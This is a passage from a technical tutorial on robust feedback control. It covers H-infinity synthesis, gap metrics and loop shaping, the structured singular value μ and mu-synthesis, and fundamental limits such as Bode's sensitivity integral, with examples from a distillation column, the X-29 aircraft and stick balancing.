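AY + YAᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y + B₁B₁ᵀ = 0.

A suitable controller exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. the first equation has a stabilising solution X with no negative eigenvalues;
2. the second has such a solution Y;
3. the largest eigenvalue of XY is less than γ².

Without the terms in γ⁻², these are the two Riccati equations of LQG, one for control and one for estimation. The new terms represent an adversary. Tedrake derives the first equation from a game in which the controller chooses u to keep the cost low while the adversary chooses the disturbance w to raise it, with a penalty of γ² per unit of disturbance energy. The adversary's best choice is w = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx. If γ is too small, the penalty is too weak to stop the adversary from driving the cost to infinity, and the equation has no suitable solution.

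The controller also resembles LQG in that it estimates the state and applies u = −B₂ᵀXx̂. But its estimator models the plant as subject to the worst disturbance for the estimated state, and it uses a larger correction gain, YC₂ᵀ multiplied by (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹. The third condition also couples the control and estimation problems, which the designer can solve separately in LQG.

No formula gives the smallest possible γ in general, so a computer searches for it. The computer tries a value, solves both equations and checks the three conditions. It then tries a lower γ if the conditions hold and a higher one if they don't, until the gap between the lowest value that worked and the highest that failed is small enough. As γ tends to infinity, the controller approaches the LQG controller.

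The plant 1/s is simple enough to solve by hand. Let a disturbance w₁ enter with the control and let noise w₂ enter the sensor, so that ẋ = w₁ + u and y = x + w₂, and let z consist of x and u. The Riccati equations for control and estimation both reduce to X²(1 − γ⁻²) = 1, which has a positive solution for every γ > 1. The third condition, which couples the two, requires X² < γ² and so raises the bound to γ > √2 ≈ 1.41. For γ = 1.5 the controller is u = −9y/(s + 7.45), and as γ approaches √2 it approaches the constant gain u = −√2·y.

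LQG with the same data gives u = −y/(s + 2). Its worst-case gain from w to z is 2.41, compared with 1.41 for the plain gain. The plain gain does worse on the LQG criterion, which is infinite because the controller passes white sensor noise directly to the actuator. The H-infinity bound also guarantees some robustness to model error, because the transfer function from w₁ to u is −T. Keeping the norm from w to z near 1.41 keeps ‖T‖∞ below that as well, so the loop remains stable under any stable relative error of up to about 70 per cent.

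This robustness comes from the choice of w and z. If w had contained only the disturbance w₁ and z only the state x, bounding the norm would not have directly limited T. An H-infinity controller is therefore robust to the errors its designer represented in the generalised plant, but may be fragile to others. It also has as many states as the generalised plant, so more elaborate weights make the controller more complex.

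### Loop shaping and the distance between plants

Multiplicative uncertainty with a stable Δ cannot represent some plants that behave almost identically to the nominal model under feedback. For example, the earlier plants P₁ = 100/(s + 1) and P₃ = 100/(s − 1) behave almost identically under the feedback C = 1. But P₃ has an unstable pole that P₁ lacks, so if P₁ is the nominal model, no stable Δ can produce P₃, whatever the weight. Lanzon, Engelken and colleagues (2011) contrast the additive and multiplicative sets of early H-infinity analysis with an approach that measures the distance between plants using metrics suited to feedback.

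One way to define such a distance is to write the plant as a ratio of two stable transfer functions, P = N/M, and allow errors in each. N and M are chosen to be coprime, meaning that they have no unstable zeros in common, and designers scale them so that |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency. For both P₁ and P₃, N is approximately 100/(s + 100), while M is approximately (s + 1)/(s + 100) for P₁ and (s − 1)/(s + 100) for P₃. The two versions of M differ by 2/(s + 100), whose magnitude is at most 0.02 at any frequency, so the change from a stable plant to an unstable one counts as a small error.

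The small-gain theorem again gives an exact limit. A loop with plant P and controller C stays stable for all errors in N and M with combined size below

b = min over ω of |1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²)·√(1 + |C|²)).

This number lies between 0 and 1. For P₁ with C = 1, it is 0.71.

The gap metric turns the same idea into a distance between any two plants. The graph of a plant is the set of all pairs of finite-energy inputs and outputs that it allows, and the gap is the sine of the largest angle between two graphs. For plants that are constant gains, the graphs are straight lines. Gains of 100 and 200 are 0.005 apart, whereas gains of 0 and 1 are 0.71 apart. This reflects how little a high-gain feedback loop depends on the exact gain. Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary introduced the metric to control theory in 1979. In 1990 Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith proved that a loop remains stable if its plant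 changes by a gap of less than b.

Glenn Vinnicombe's ν-gap (nu-gap) of 1992 is never larger than the gap and is easier to compute. Provided that a condition on the Nyquist curves of the two plants holds, it equals the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²)·√(1 + |P₂|²)),

and otherwise it is 1. The same guarantee applies, so a loop remains stable for every plant within a ν-gap of b. The distance from P₁ to the unstable P₃ is 0.02, far below 0.71, so the theorem guarantees that C = 1 stabilises P₃ too. The distance from P₁ to P₂, the plant with two extra lags of 25 milliseconds, is 0.89, so there is no guarantee, and that loop is in fact unstable. The metric thus ranks the plants by their behaviour under feedback, where the open-loop step responses had ranked them the wrong way round.

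The distances depend on units, because changing the output from metres to millimetres multiplies P by 1,000. H-infinity loop shaping, which Duncan McFarlane and Keith Glover developed around 1990, uses this dependence in the design. The engineer first multiplies the plant by weights that give the loop the classical shape, with high gain at low frequency for performance and low gain at high frequency, where the model is unreliable. A computer then finds the controller with the largest b for this shaped plant. The optimum follows directly from two LQG Riccati equations, with no search over γ. The final controller combines this controller with the weights.

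The value of b indicates whether the chosen shape was reasonable. For a loop with one input and one output, it guarantees a gain margin of at least (1 + b)/(1 − b) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin b, so b = 0.3 gives a factor of 1.86 and 35°. If the largest achievable b is much smaller, the plant can't achieve the chosen shape with adequate margins, and the engineer has to relax the shape, usually by lowering the bandwidth. An unstable pole in the plant can make lowering the bandwidth impossible, as the section on limits explains.

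Loop shaping appeals to engineers trained in classical methods because they specify one curve instead of several weights on S and T. In 1993, a group that included Georgiou and Smith used gap-metric designs to damp vibrations in large flexible structures at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1995, Rick Hyde, Glover and G. T. Shanks reported the first flight of an H-infinity control law on an aircraft that can take off and land vertically.

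## The structured singular value and mu-synthesis

The methods of the previous section measure model error by its overall size, either as the norm of a single block Δ or as a distance between plants. Engineers often also know where errors enter the system, since each actuator, sensor and uncertain coefficient has its own error. The structured singular value μ, which Doyle introduced in 1982, uses this knowledge to measure how much error a loop tolerates.

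### Why separate margins mislead

Most control systems consist of several loops that affect one another. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives the example of an espresso machine with one controller for water temperature and another for water pressure. An engineer can tune each controller and check its margins separately, but because the loops interact, those margins may be a poor guide to the robustness of the whole machine.

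A small example shows how misleading they can be. Take a loop with two actuators and the complementary sensitivity

T(s) = 1/(s + 1) · [1, 10; −10, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. If the actuators deliver 1 + δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the force in the model, the modes of the closed loop are the roots of

s² + (2 + δ₁ + δ₂)s + 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101δ₁δ₂.

With δ₂ = 0 the characteristic polynomial factors into (s + 1)(s + 1 + δ₁), so the loop is stable for every δ₁ above −1. The same holds for δ₂ when δ₁ = 0. Each actuator therefore has an infinite gain margin when the other is exactly as modelled. But if one actuator is 10 per cent too strong and the other 10 per cent too weak, the polynomial's constant term becomes −0.01 and the loop is unstable.

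Putting all the error into one matrix-valued block Δ would include this combination, but it would also include errors in which a command to one actuator moves the other. If the actuators are physically separate, the test then covers faults that cannot happen.

### Three answers for one matrix

At a single frequency, every signal is a list of complex numbers and every linear system is a matrix. Let Δ contain the errors, with input u and output v = Δu, and let M represent the rest of the loop, so that u = Mv. If I − MΔ has an inverse, the only solution is u = v = 0. If it has no inverse, signals can circulate indefinitely without any input, and the loop is at the boundary of instability.

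Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define μ as the inverse of the size of the smallest error that does this:

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0}.

If no error with that structure makes I − MΔ singular, μ is 0. The largest singular value, σ̄, is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For a stable system with several inputs and outputs, the H-infinity norm is the peak of σ̄ over all frequencies.

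Consider M = [5, −50; 0.5, −5] under three assumptions about the error.

Suppose both channels have the same gain error δ. Both eigenvalues of M are 0, so det(I − δM) = 1 for every δ, and a common error of any size is harmless.

If the two channels have independent errors δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − 5(δ₁ − δ₂), which reaches zero when δ₁ exceeds δ₂ by 0.2. The smallest errors that do this are 10 per cent up in the first channel and 10 per cent down in the second, so μ = 1/0.1 = 10. An engineer who varied one channel at a time would have found a limit of 20 per cent.

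If Δ can be any matrix, part of the first channel's signal can leak into the second. M multiplies a signal passing from the second channel to the first by −50, so a leak of −2 per cent is enough to sustain a signal. The exact limit is 1/σ̄(M) = 1/50.5, or 1.98 per cent.

The same matrix tolerates unlimited error, 10 per cent error or 2 per cent error, depending on which errors the engineer believes are possible. Recht gives a more extreme example, a matrix with eigenvalues of ½ and a largest singular value of about 250. It tolerates a common gain error of up to 2 but an arbitrary matrix error of only 0.004.

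In general, ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M), where the spectral radius ρ(M) is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of M. The smallest harmful error has size 1/ρ(M) if it must be the same complex gain error in every channel, and 1/σ̄(M) if it can be any matrix. Every structure allows all errors of the first kind and only some of the second, so the size of its smallest harmful error, 1/μ(M), lies between these two values.

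### Building the blocks

To apply μ, the engineer describes the error in each component separately. In Packard and Doyle's example of a mass on a spring with a damper, the mass is m̄(1 + w_m δ_m), where m̄ is the nominal value, w_m is the largest relative error and δ_m lies between −1 and 1. The damping and stiffness have the same form. The engineer then redraws the diagram with all the known parts in one system M and all the errors in a matrix Δ, which has one block per error on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The block for an uncertain coefficient is a single number, repeated along the diagonal if the coefficient affects several parts of the model. The block for missing dynamics in a component with several inputs and outputs is a full matrix.

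This rearrangement always works for linear systems with errors of this form, because connecting such systems gives another system of the same kind. Doyle, Packard and Zhou (1991), in *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and µ*, point out that unstructured errors in individual components therefore become structured errors in the whole system.

Assume that M is stable and that the weights scale each block to norm at most 1. The loop is stable for every stable Δ with the given structure exactly when

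μ(M(jω)) < 1 at every frequency.

With a single full block, μ equals σ̄ and the μ test is the small-gain test. If the peak of μ is β, the loop tolerates all errors smaller than 1/β times the assumed size.

### Bounds from above and below

The definition of μ does not provide an efficient way to compute it, so engineers compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound uses scaling matrices D that satisfy DΔ = ΔD for every Δ with the given structure. For independent channels, D is diagonal, and applying it amounts to changing the units in which each channel measures its signals. This does not affect whether the loop is singular, since

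det(I − MΔ) = det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ).

So M and DMD⁻¹ have the same μ, and σ̄(DMD⁻¹) is an upper bound on μ for every such D. In the example, scaling with D = diag(0.1, 1) turns M into [5, −5; 5, −5] and reduces the largest singular value from 50.5 to 10, which equals μ.

A computer can find the best D efficiently. The condition σ̄(DMD⁻¹) < β holds exactly when M\*XM − β²X is negative definite, where X = D\*D and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. This is a linear matrix inequality, a convex constraint on X, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

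Even with the best D, the bound can exceed μ. Suppose all errors are complex, and let S be the number of blocks that consist of one repeated number and F the number of full blocks. Doyle, Packard and Zhou report that the bound is exact for every M if 2S + F is at most 3, and that otherwise there are matrices for which it is too large. Packard and Doyle reproduce an example with four separate 1-by-1 blocks in which μ is about 0.873 and the bound is 1. With repeated blocks, they construct matrices for which μ is 1 and the bound comes as close as desired to 1 + √2, about 2.41. When the bound is near 2.41, the test certifies less than half of the error the loop can tolerate.

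The lower bound comes from a search for a specific harmful error. Packard and Doyle prove that, for complex errors, μ is the largest value of ρ(QM) over all matrices Q that have the structure of Δ and preserve the length of every vector. In the example, Q with diagonal entries 1 and −1 gives ρ(QM) = 10, which equals the upper bound.

A power iteration handles larger problems. It repeatedly multiplies vectors by M and its conjugate transpose, adjusting each block of the vectors between multiplications. With one repeated block, this is the standard power method for the largest eigenvalue, and with one full block, it is the standard method for the largest singular value. In other cases, the iteration sometimes cycles without converging, or settles on a value below μ or even below ρ(M). When it converges, it yields an error that makes the loop singular, so the engineer knows that no guarantee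 can extend to errors of that size. If this lower bound is far below the upper bound, the engineer cannot tell whether the loop is fragile or the upper bound is loose.

The D-scaled test normally uses a different D at each frequency, and its guarantee then covers only linear errors that do not change with time, which excludes an actuator whose gain drifts. Doyle, Packard and Zhou show that if a single D works at all frequencies, the guarantee also covers errors that vary arbitrarily with time. This test is stricter, and the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Integral quadratic constraints, covered in a later section, extend the idea to more kinds of nonlinear and time-varying components.

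### Real coefficients and computational hardness

An error in a mass or a stiffness is a real number, but the bounds above allow complex errors. If M is the single number 2j, no real δ makes 1 − 2jδ equal to zero, so μ is 0 for real errors. For complex errors μ is 2, because δ = −0.5j makes the expression zero. Treating real errors as complex is therefore safe but may be very conservative.

Restricting the errors to real numbers makes the computation harder. Young and Doyle (1990), in *Computation of µ with Real and Complex Uncertainties*, show that a search for the worst case needs to consider complex errors only at their maximum size but must cover the whole range of real ones. They extend the power iteration to this mixed problem, again with no guarantee that it finds the true maximum.

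Braatz and co-authors proved in 1994 that computing μ with real or mixed errors is NP-hard, and Toker and Özbay extended this to purely complex errors. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

In *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, Fu proves a stronger result for real errors. The proof begins with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical clauses with three terms each. Fu converts the list into a polynomial f(x₁, …, xₙ) that has a real zero exactly when such a choice exists. One part of f is the sum of xᵢ²(xᵢ − 1)², which is zero only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. The other part is then zero only if every clause contains a true term. Fu then constructs a matrix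 M for which det(I − ΔM) = f(x), where the xᵢ are the real errors in Δ. So μ is zero exactly when the clauses have no solution, which makes deciding whether μ is zero NP-hard.

This also means that no polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to approximate μ to within any factor, however large, unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Such an algorithm would have to return 0 if and only if μ is 0. The theorem does not imply that computing μ takes exponential time. For complex errors, Fu cites a result by Megretski that the D-scaled bound exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the matrix.

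These hardness results concern worst-case matrices, and Fu warns against taking them as a reason to stop looking for efficient algorithms. An upper bound below 1 still proves robust stability, however hard μ is to compute, but hardness limits how tight the bound is guaranteed to be. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time test that never wrongly certifies a system as robustly stable must be extremely conservative for some systems with many uncertain coefficients.

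### Performance as one more block

The tests so far concern stability, but an engineer also wants good performance for every plant in the set. The signal d contains the disturbances and commands, and e contains the weighted errors, scaled so that the performance requirement is that the norm from d to e is below 1. Suppose an additional block Δ_P, which can be any stable system with norm at most 1, feeds e back to d. By the small-gain theorem, the resulting loop is stable for every such Δ_P exactly when the performance requirement is met.

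Adding the fictitious perturbation Δ_P to the model errors Δ turns robust performance into a robust stability problem. Packard and Doyle call the underlying matrix result the main loop theorem. The loop meets the performance requirement for every plant in the set exactly when μ, computed for the structure that contains both Δ and Δ_P, is below 1 at every frequency.

For a loop with one input and one output and multiplicative error, this μ is |W_P S| + |WT|, the sum from the previous section. If a design passes the separate tests for nominal performance and robust stability, each term is below 1, so μ is below 2 and can exceed the robust performance limit of 1 only by less than a factor of 2. A design with several inputs and outputs can pass both tests and exceed that limit by far more.

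### A distillation column

The best-known demonstration comes from Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. In their example, the light component should make up 99 per cent of the top product and 1 per cent of the bottom product. The controller adjusts the reflux, which is liquid returned to the top of the column, and the boilup, which is vapour rising from the bottom. Their deliberately simple model has a time constant of 75 minutes and the gain matrix

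G = [0.878, −0.864; 1.082, −1.096].

The singular values of G are 1.972 and 0.0139, a ratio of 141.7. Changing reflux and boilup in opposite directions alters how much of each product leaves the column and strongly affects the products' composition. Raising both together makes the products only slightly purer.

An obvious design inverts the model, so the controller makes large changes in the weak direction and small ones in the strong direction. In simulation with a perfect model, each composition then follows its command with a time constant of 1.43 minutes. Skogestad and colleagues then made the reflux change by 20 per cent more than commanded and the boilup by 20 per cent less, which they consider a reasonable error for this industry. When they commanded a one-unit change in the top composition alone, both compositions moved by about six units before settling. The controller had commanded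 large, nearly equal changes in the two flows, and the actuator errors created a difference between the flows, to which the column is extremely sensitive.

The table gives the peak values of the three tests, allowing for errors in each input of up to 20 per cent at low frequency and more than 100 per cent at high frequency. A design passes a test if its peak value is below 1. The PI controllers respond to the current gap between the output and its target, and to the accumulated total of that gap.

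| Controller | Nominal performance | Robust stability | Robust performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse of the model | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Inverse of the model, gain reduced fivefold | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.29 |
| Two separate PI controllers | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| μ-synthesis | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

The inverse-based controller easily passes the first two tests and would remain stable with almost twice the assumed error, but its mu value for robust performance is 5.78. By the main loop theorem, even if the input errors were 5.78 times smaller than assumed, or about 3.5 per cent at low frequency, the worst response would still exceed the specification by a factor of 5.78. The PI controllers are much less sensitive to error but take about 30 minutes to correct a disturbance in the weak direction.

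Where the error enters matters as much as its size. If the same relative error affected the column's outputs instead of its inputs, the value for the inverse-based controller would fall from 5.78 to 0.96. The value also depends on the choice of inputs. When the controller adjusts the flow of top product directly instead of the reflux, an inverse-based design has a value of 0.97, because errors in boilup no longer disturb the product flow. A full error block would raise this to about 4.1 by allowing a coupling between the inputs that the real column doesn't have. For the original choice of inputs, the full block and the separate errors happen to give the same values.

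Separate blocks can also be too pessimistic, because μ is calculated as if they vary independently. If the four gains in G varied independently, errors of 0.7 per cent could make the matrix singular. In a real column the gains vary together and the matrix does not become singular, so Skogestad and colleagues represent the variation with a single shared error.

They also test errors that the original set left out. Adding 35 per cent uncertainty in the time constants raises the robust stability value of the inverse-based controller from 0.53 to 4.77. The μ-synthesis controller's robust stability value stays just below the limit of 1, at 0.99, while its robust performance value rises from 1.06 to 1.29.

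The column model is crude, but in a more realistic study, *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column*, Skogestad and Morari (1988) also find that input errors rule out a controller that inverts the steady-state gains.

### D-K iteration

Mu-synthesis looks for a controller K that makes the peak of μ as small as possible. Since μ itself is hard to compute, the standard method minimises the D-scaled upper bound by alternating between two steps:

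1. With D fixed, include it in the generalised plant and find the best K by H-infinity synthesis.
2. With K fixed, find the best D at each frequency and fit a transfer function to the results.

The engineer usually starts with D = I and repeats the steps until the peak stops falling. Because every fitted D adds states to the generalised plant, the controllers can become very large. Skogestad and colleagues reduced theirs to six states.

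A computer can solve each step reliably, but the alternation may stop where changing K or D alone does not help, even though changing both would. Packard and Doyle knew of no convex method for the joint problem, though there are exceptions, such as controllers that measure the whole state and use a constant D. A final value below 1 proves that the design works for the assumed set, but a value above 1 does not, in general, rule out a better controller. This includes the column's 1.06, which Skogestad and colleagues obtained with a simplified procedure and describe as not quite optimal. They expected engineers to use μ mainly for analysis and seldom to install the optimised controller unchanged.

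Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle (1999) later produced a complete design for a related problem, a distillation benchmark set for a 1991 control conference. Their design, presented in *Two-degree-of-freedom controller design for an ill-conditioned distillation process*, met every requirement of the benchmark. They paid special attention to translating those requirements into frequency weights, which μ-synthesis leaves to the engineer.

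### Mu-synthesis by policy search

D-K iteration needs the equations of the nominal model. *Model-Free µ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a simulator that the algorithm can run but not inspect. In the K-step, one learner adjusts the controller's gains while another learns the disturbances that harm it most, much like the adversary in H-infinity synthesis. In the D-step, the algorithm changes each entry of D slightly, uses simulations to estimate the effect on the norm, and adjusts D in the direction that reduces the norm.

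Keivan and colleagues tested the method on two masses joined by a spring, with an error of up to 25 per cent in each of two inputs. After five rounds and about 2,500 updates of the controller, the upper bound came within 2 per cent of the value from ordinary D-K iteration. This took about 25 minutes on a laptop, far longer than the method that uses the equations. They have no proof that the algorithm converges in general.

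The simulations also provide weaker evidence than the equations. They cover a finite time and typically underestimate the H-infinity norm, whereas a guarantee requires an upper bound. Keivan and colleagues add a small allowance to each estimate and tune that allowance for each problem. The method also requires a description of the expected errors. The simulator must include the channels through which they enter, and the 25 per cent limit was an assumption of the experiment.

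## How much model error any linear controller can tolerate

For some plants and uncertainty sets, no linear controller stabilises the whole set, so mu-synthesis and every other method of designing one must fail. Engineers can often check this with a short calculation before they design anything.

### Disturbance rejection against error tolerance

Rejecting disturbances requires a small |S|, and tolerating a relative model error of size |W| requires |T| < 1/|W|. Since S + T = 1, |S| and |T| cannot both be small at the same frequency.

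If the model may be wrong by 200 per cent at some frequency, |T| must stay below 0.5 there. Then |S| is above 0.5, so feedback cannot halve a disturbance at that frequency. Reducing disturbances tenfold requires |T| of at least 0.9, which limits the tolerable error at that frequency to at most 111 per cent. Reducing disturbances and tolerating model error hardly conflict when the error is far below 100 per cent, as it usually is at low frequency.

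With a stable plant, the engineer can always lower the gain until T is almost zero. The loop then tolerates a very large stable error, although the feedback achieves almost nothing. The engineer can't do this with an unstable plant, because it needs feedback to work at all.

### The unstable-pole limit

If the plant has an unstable pole at a positive number p, a deviation grows like e^(pt) without control. P(s) is infinite at s = p, and so is L unless the controller cancels the pole with a zero of its own. Such a controller would not stabilise the loop, because the mode would keep growing inside the plant. So S(p) = 0 and T(p) = 1 for every controller that stabilises the loop.

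By the maximum modulus principle, the magnitude of a stable transfer function anywhere in the right half of the complex plane is at most its peak over all frequencies. *Limitations for SISO systems* applies this to WT:

‖WT‖∞ ≥ |W(p)T(p)| = |W(p)|.

Robust stability requires ‖WT‖∞ < 1. If |W(p)| is 1 or more, no linear controller is robust over the set.

Take a pole at 10 radians per second and the delay weight W = τs from the section on H-infinity design. Then |W(p)| = 10τ, and the set becomes uncontrollable at τ = 0.1 seconds. One member of the set shows why. Let P₀ = 1/(s − 10) and Δ = −1, which the set allows. The plant is then

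P = (1 − 0.1s)/(s − 10) = −0.1.

The actuator no longer affects the growing mode, so the unstable pole disappears from the transfer function and no controller of any kind can stabilise this plant.

Just below the limit, a controller can still be robust, but it performs poorly. A constant gain k > 10 gives ‖WT‖∞ = kτ, so k = 11 passes the test for every τ below 0.091 seconds. But S then equals −10 at zero frequency, so the loop amplifies slow disturbances at the output tenfold. Raising k to 20 reduces |S| to 1 at all frequencies but lowers the limit on τ to 0.05 seconds.

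The limit applies to the whole set. If the only possible error is a pure delay, the controller C = 10.1 + 0.9s stabilises the same plant for every delay up to 0.18 seconds.

*Limitations for SISO systems* also derives a rule of thumb from the limit. If the weight allows |T| to reach 2 at low frequency, the bandwidth of T must exceed 2p. A delay θ in the plant, by contrast, limits the bandwidth to about 1/θ.

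### Bode's sensitivity integral

The unstable-pole limit concerns T. A second limit, Bode's sensitivity integral, concerns S. If the loop is stable and L has at least two more poles than zeros, then

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L), from ω = 0 to infinity.

The logarithm of |S| is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If L has no unstable poles, the negative and positive areas under the curve cancel. Unstable poles make the positive area larger. Pushing |S| down at some frequencies therefore raises it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

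Schuster (2025), in *ME 450*, uses the Nyquist plot to explain why some amplification is unavoidable. When L has two more poles than zeros, it lags by about half a cycle at high frequency, so the curve passes less than 1 away from the critical point −1, and |S| exceeds 1 there. The simplest car loop, L = 19/(20s + 1), avoids this because it has only one more pole than zeros. Adding an engine lag adds another pole, which makes amplification unavoidable.

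Suppose a stable loop has to reduce disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. This creates a negative area of 2.3. If the loop spreads the matching positive area evenly from 1 to 10 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances in that range by 29 per cent. If it has to fit all of that area between 1 and 2 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances there tenfold.

A designer cannot make the amplification negligible by spreading the area over an unlimited range of frequencies. L would have to follow a precise curve over a wide range, and no engineer knows a physical plant that well. Gunter Stein, who developed loop transfer recovery with Doyle, made this argument in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture later published as Stein (2003). He therefore defines an available bandwidth Ω, up to which the loop can stay close to its design. Beyond Ω, the engineer can guarantee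 only that the loop gain falls quickly, so |S| is close to 1 and adds almost nothing to the integral.

For a plant with one unstable pole p, the area πp must then fit between 0 and Ω. The average of ln|S| over that range is πp/Ω, and the peak cannot be lower than the average, so

peak of |S| ≥ exp(πp/Ω).

For p = 6 and Ω = 40 radians per second, the bound is about 1.6. A controller could reach it only if |S| equaled 1.6 at every frequency up to Ω, so it would not reject disturbances at any frequency.

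### The X-29

Those two numbers come from the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to improve its efficiency. Lift acts farther forward at subsonic speeds, which made the aircraft far more unstable there. In some conditions p was 6 radians per second, so a deviation in pitch doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

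Stein estimated the available bandwidth by going through the hardware:

| Component | Usable up to (radians per second) |
| --- | --- |
| Sensors | 120 or more |
| Airflow over the control surfaces | 100 |
| Actuators | 70 |
| Airframe, before it bends | 40 |
| Flight computers | 30–40 |

Stein took the available bandwidth Ω of the whole loop to be 40 radians per second. The aircraft also had to reject disturbances up to a frequency Ω₁ of about 3 radians per second. If |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ and then stays flat up to Ω, its lowest possible peak becomes exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ω), which Stein puts at about 1.75 for the X-29. A realisable loop of nearly this shape had a phase margin of 35°, below the 45° that the military specification required.

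Several design teams using modern synthesis methods didn't notice the problem until late, and none found a controller that met the specification. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein's rule of thumb for later aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), a later NASA analysis, used detailed linear models of the X-29 and confirmed the integral numerically. It also supported the figure of 40 radians per second for the available bandwidth, but for a different reason. The first bending modes began at about 70 radians per second and the computers were fast enough, so the main restriction was an actuator lag at 20 radians per second. The control law partly compensated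 for this lag, raising the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware alone.

Peak sensitivity also constrains phase margin less tightly than Stein's account suggests. A peak of 1.75 guarantees a phase margin of only 33°, but the actual margin can be larger. One of Grauer's models has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of 45°.

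Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, a supersonic aircraft about half as unstable as the X-29. With Ω estimated from the hardware, the method predicted lower sensitivity peaks than the detailed models showed, although the aircraft's gain and phase margins were still acceptable. Grauer concludes that the calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. The integral is exact, so the imprecision comes from Ω, which is a judgement about where the model stops being reliable.

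All these figures also assume small signals. When Stein simulated the X-29 loop with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, the loop handled small commands but diverged on a slightly larger one.

### Balancing a stick

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) describes a demonstration that needs only an extendable pointer. A person balances the pointer upright on one hand while watching its tip. For a light stick, the unstable pole p is approximately √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is the effective length, two thirds of the actual length. A shorter stick has a larger p and falls faster.

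The person also reacts late, by a delay τ that Leong and Doyle put at about 0.3 seconds, mostly because vision is slow. Every signal round the loop passes through this delay, so T contains the factor e^(−τs). At s = p, this factor equals e^(−τp), yet T(p) must equal 1. The rest of T must therefore equal e^(τp) at that point. Since a delay does not change the amplitude of a sine wave, the maximum modulus principle gives

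‖T‖∞ ≥ e^(τp).

The table evaluates this bound for three of the delays that Leong and Doyle consider.

| Effective length | Delay 0.2 s | Delay 0.3 s | Delay 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 m | 2.4 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 m | 3.5 | 6.5 | 23 |

T describes how errors in what the eye sees affect the position of the stick, so with a peak of 6.5 the loop amplifies the worst visual error at least 6.5 times. The peak also limits how much model error the loop can tolerate, which is at most 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, if the relative error can be equally large at every frequency.

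Where the person looks matters more than the stick's length. Watching a point below the effective length l adds a zero in the right half-plane at q = √(g/(l − l₀)), where l₀ is the height of that point, and multiplies the bound by (q + p)/|q − p|. For l = 1 metre and a delay of 0.3 seconds, lowering the gaze to 0.5 metres raises the bound from 2.6 to about 15. Halving the length instead, and watching the stick at its new effective length, raises the bound only to 3.8. The person will feel the difference only if a cap or something else blocks the view of the tip, because peripheral vision otherwise supplies the missing information.

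The evidence for this model is mostly qualitative. Leong and Doyle take the delay from earlier research and publish calculated curves rather than results from their own trials. Their simple model amplifies noise most at 1 to 2 cycles per second, the same frequency at which sticks sway in experiments. Readers can easily check the predicted order of difficulty at home. Stein reaches a similar conclusion from the sensitivity integral. When he uses an available bandwidth of about 2 cycles per second for a human, the minimum peak of |S| rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

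### Robust yet fragile

Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, extend this reasoning to complex systems in general. They argue that the complexity of organisms and advanced technology comes mainly from mechanisms that make them robust, and that these mechanisms necessarily create new fragilities. The mechanisms are hard to notice when they work, because they prevent skids, stalls and crashes, but their failures can be catastrophic. They also apply the idea to the brain, suggesting that visual illusions may be a side effect of the internal models that robust control requires.

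Bode's integral proves a version of this claim for linear loops, since reducing sensitivity at some frequencies must increase it at others. The size of the necessary increase depends on the bandwidth the hardware allows. In the earlier example of tenfold disturbance rejection up to 1 radian per second, an available bandwidth of 100 radians per second would reduce the necessary amplification to about 2 per cent. The integral therefore doesn't prove that every robust system has a dangerous weakness, and it doesn't apply directly to systems that no linear loop describes. For brains and computer networks, Doyle and Csete rely on case studies and analogy.

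### When no guarantee exists

A bound on model error that covers every plant the engineer considers possible can be so large that no controller has a guarantee. The engineer then has to change the facts behind the calculation, because reducing W until the software returns a controller produces a guarantee that leaves out some of those plants.

A better model is one way to do so. In the example with p = 10 and τ = 0.1, if tests show that the delay is always 0.1 seconds, the engineer can move it from the uncertainty set into the nominal model. The stick-balancing bound still applies and requires |T| to peak at e (about 2.7) or higher, so any remaining relative error must stay below 37 per cent if it can occur at every frequency.

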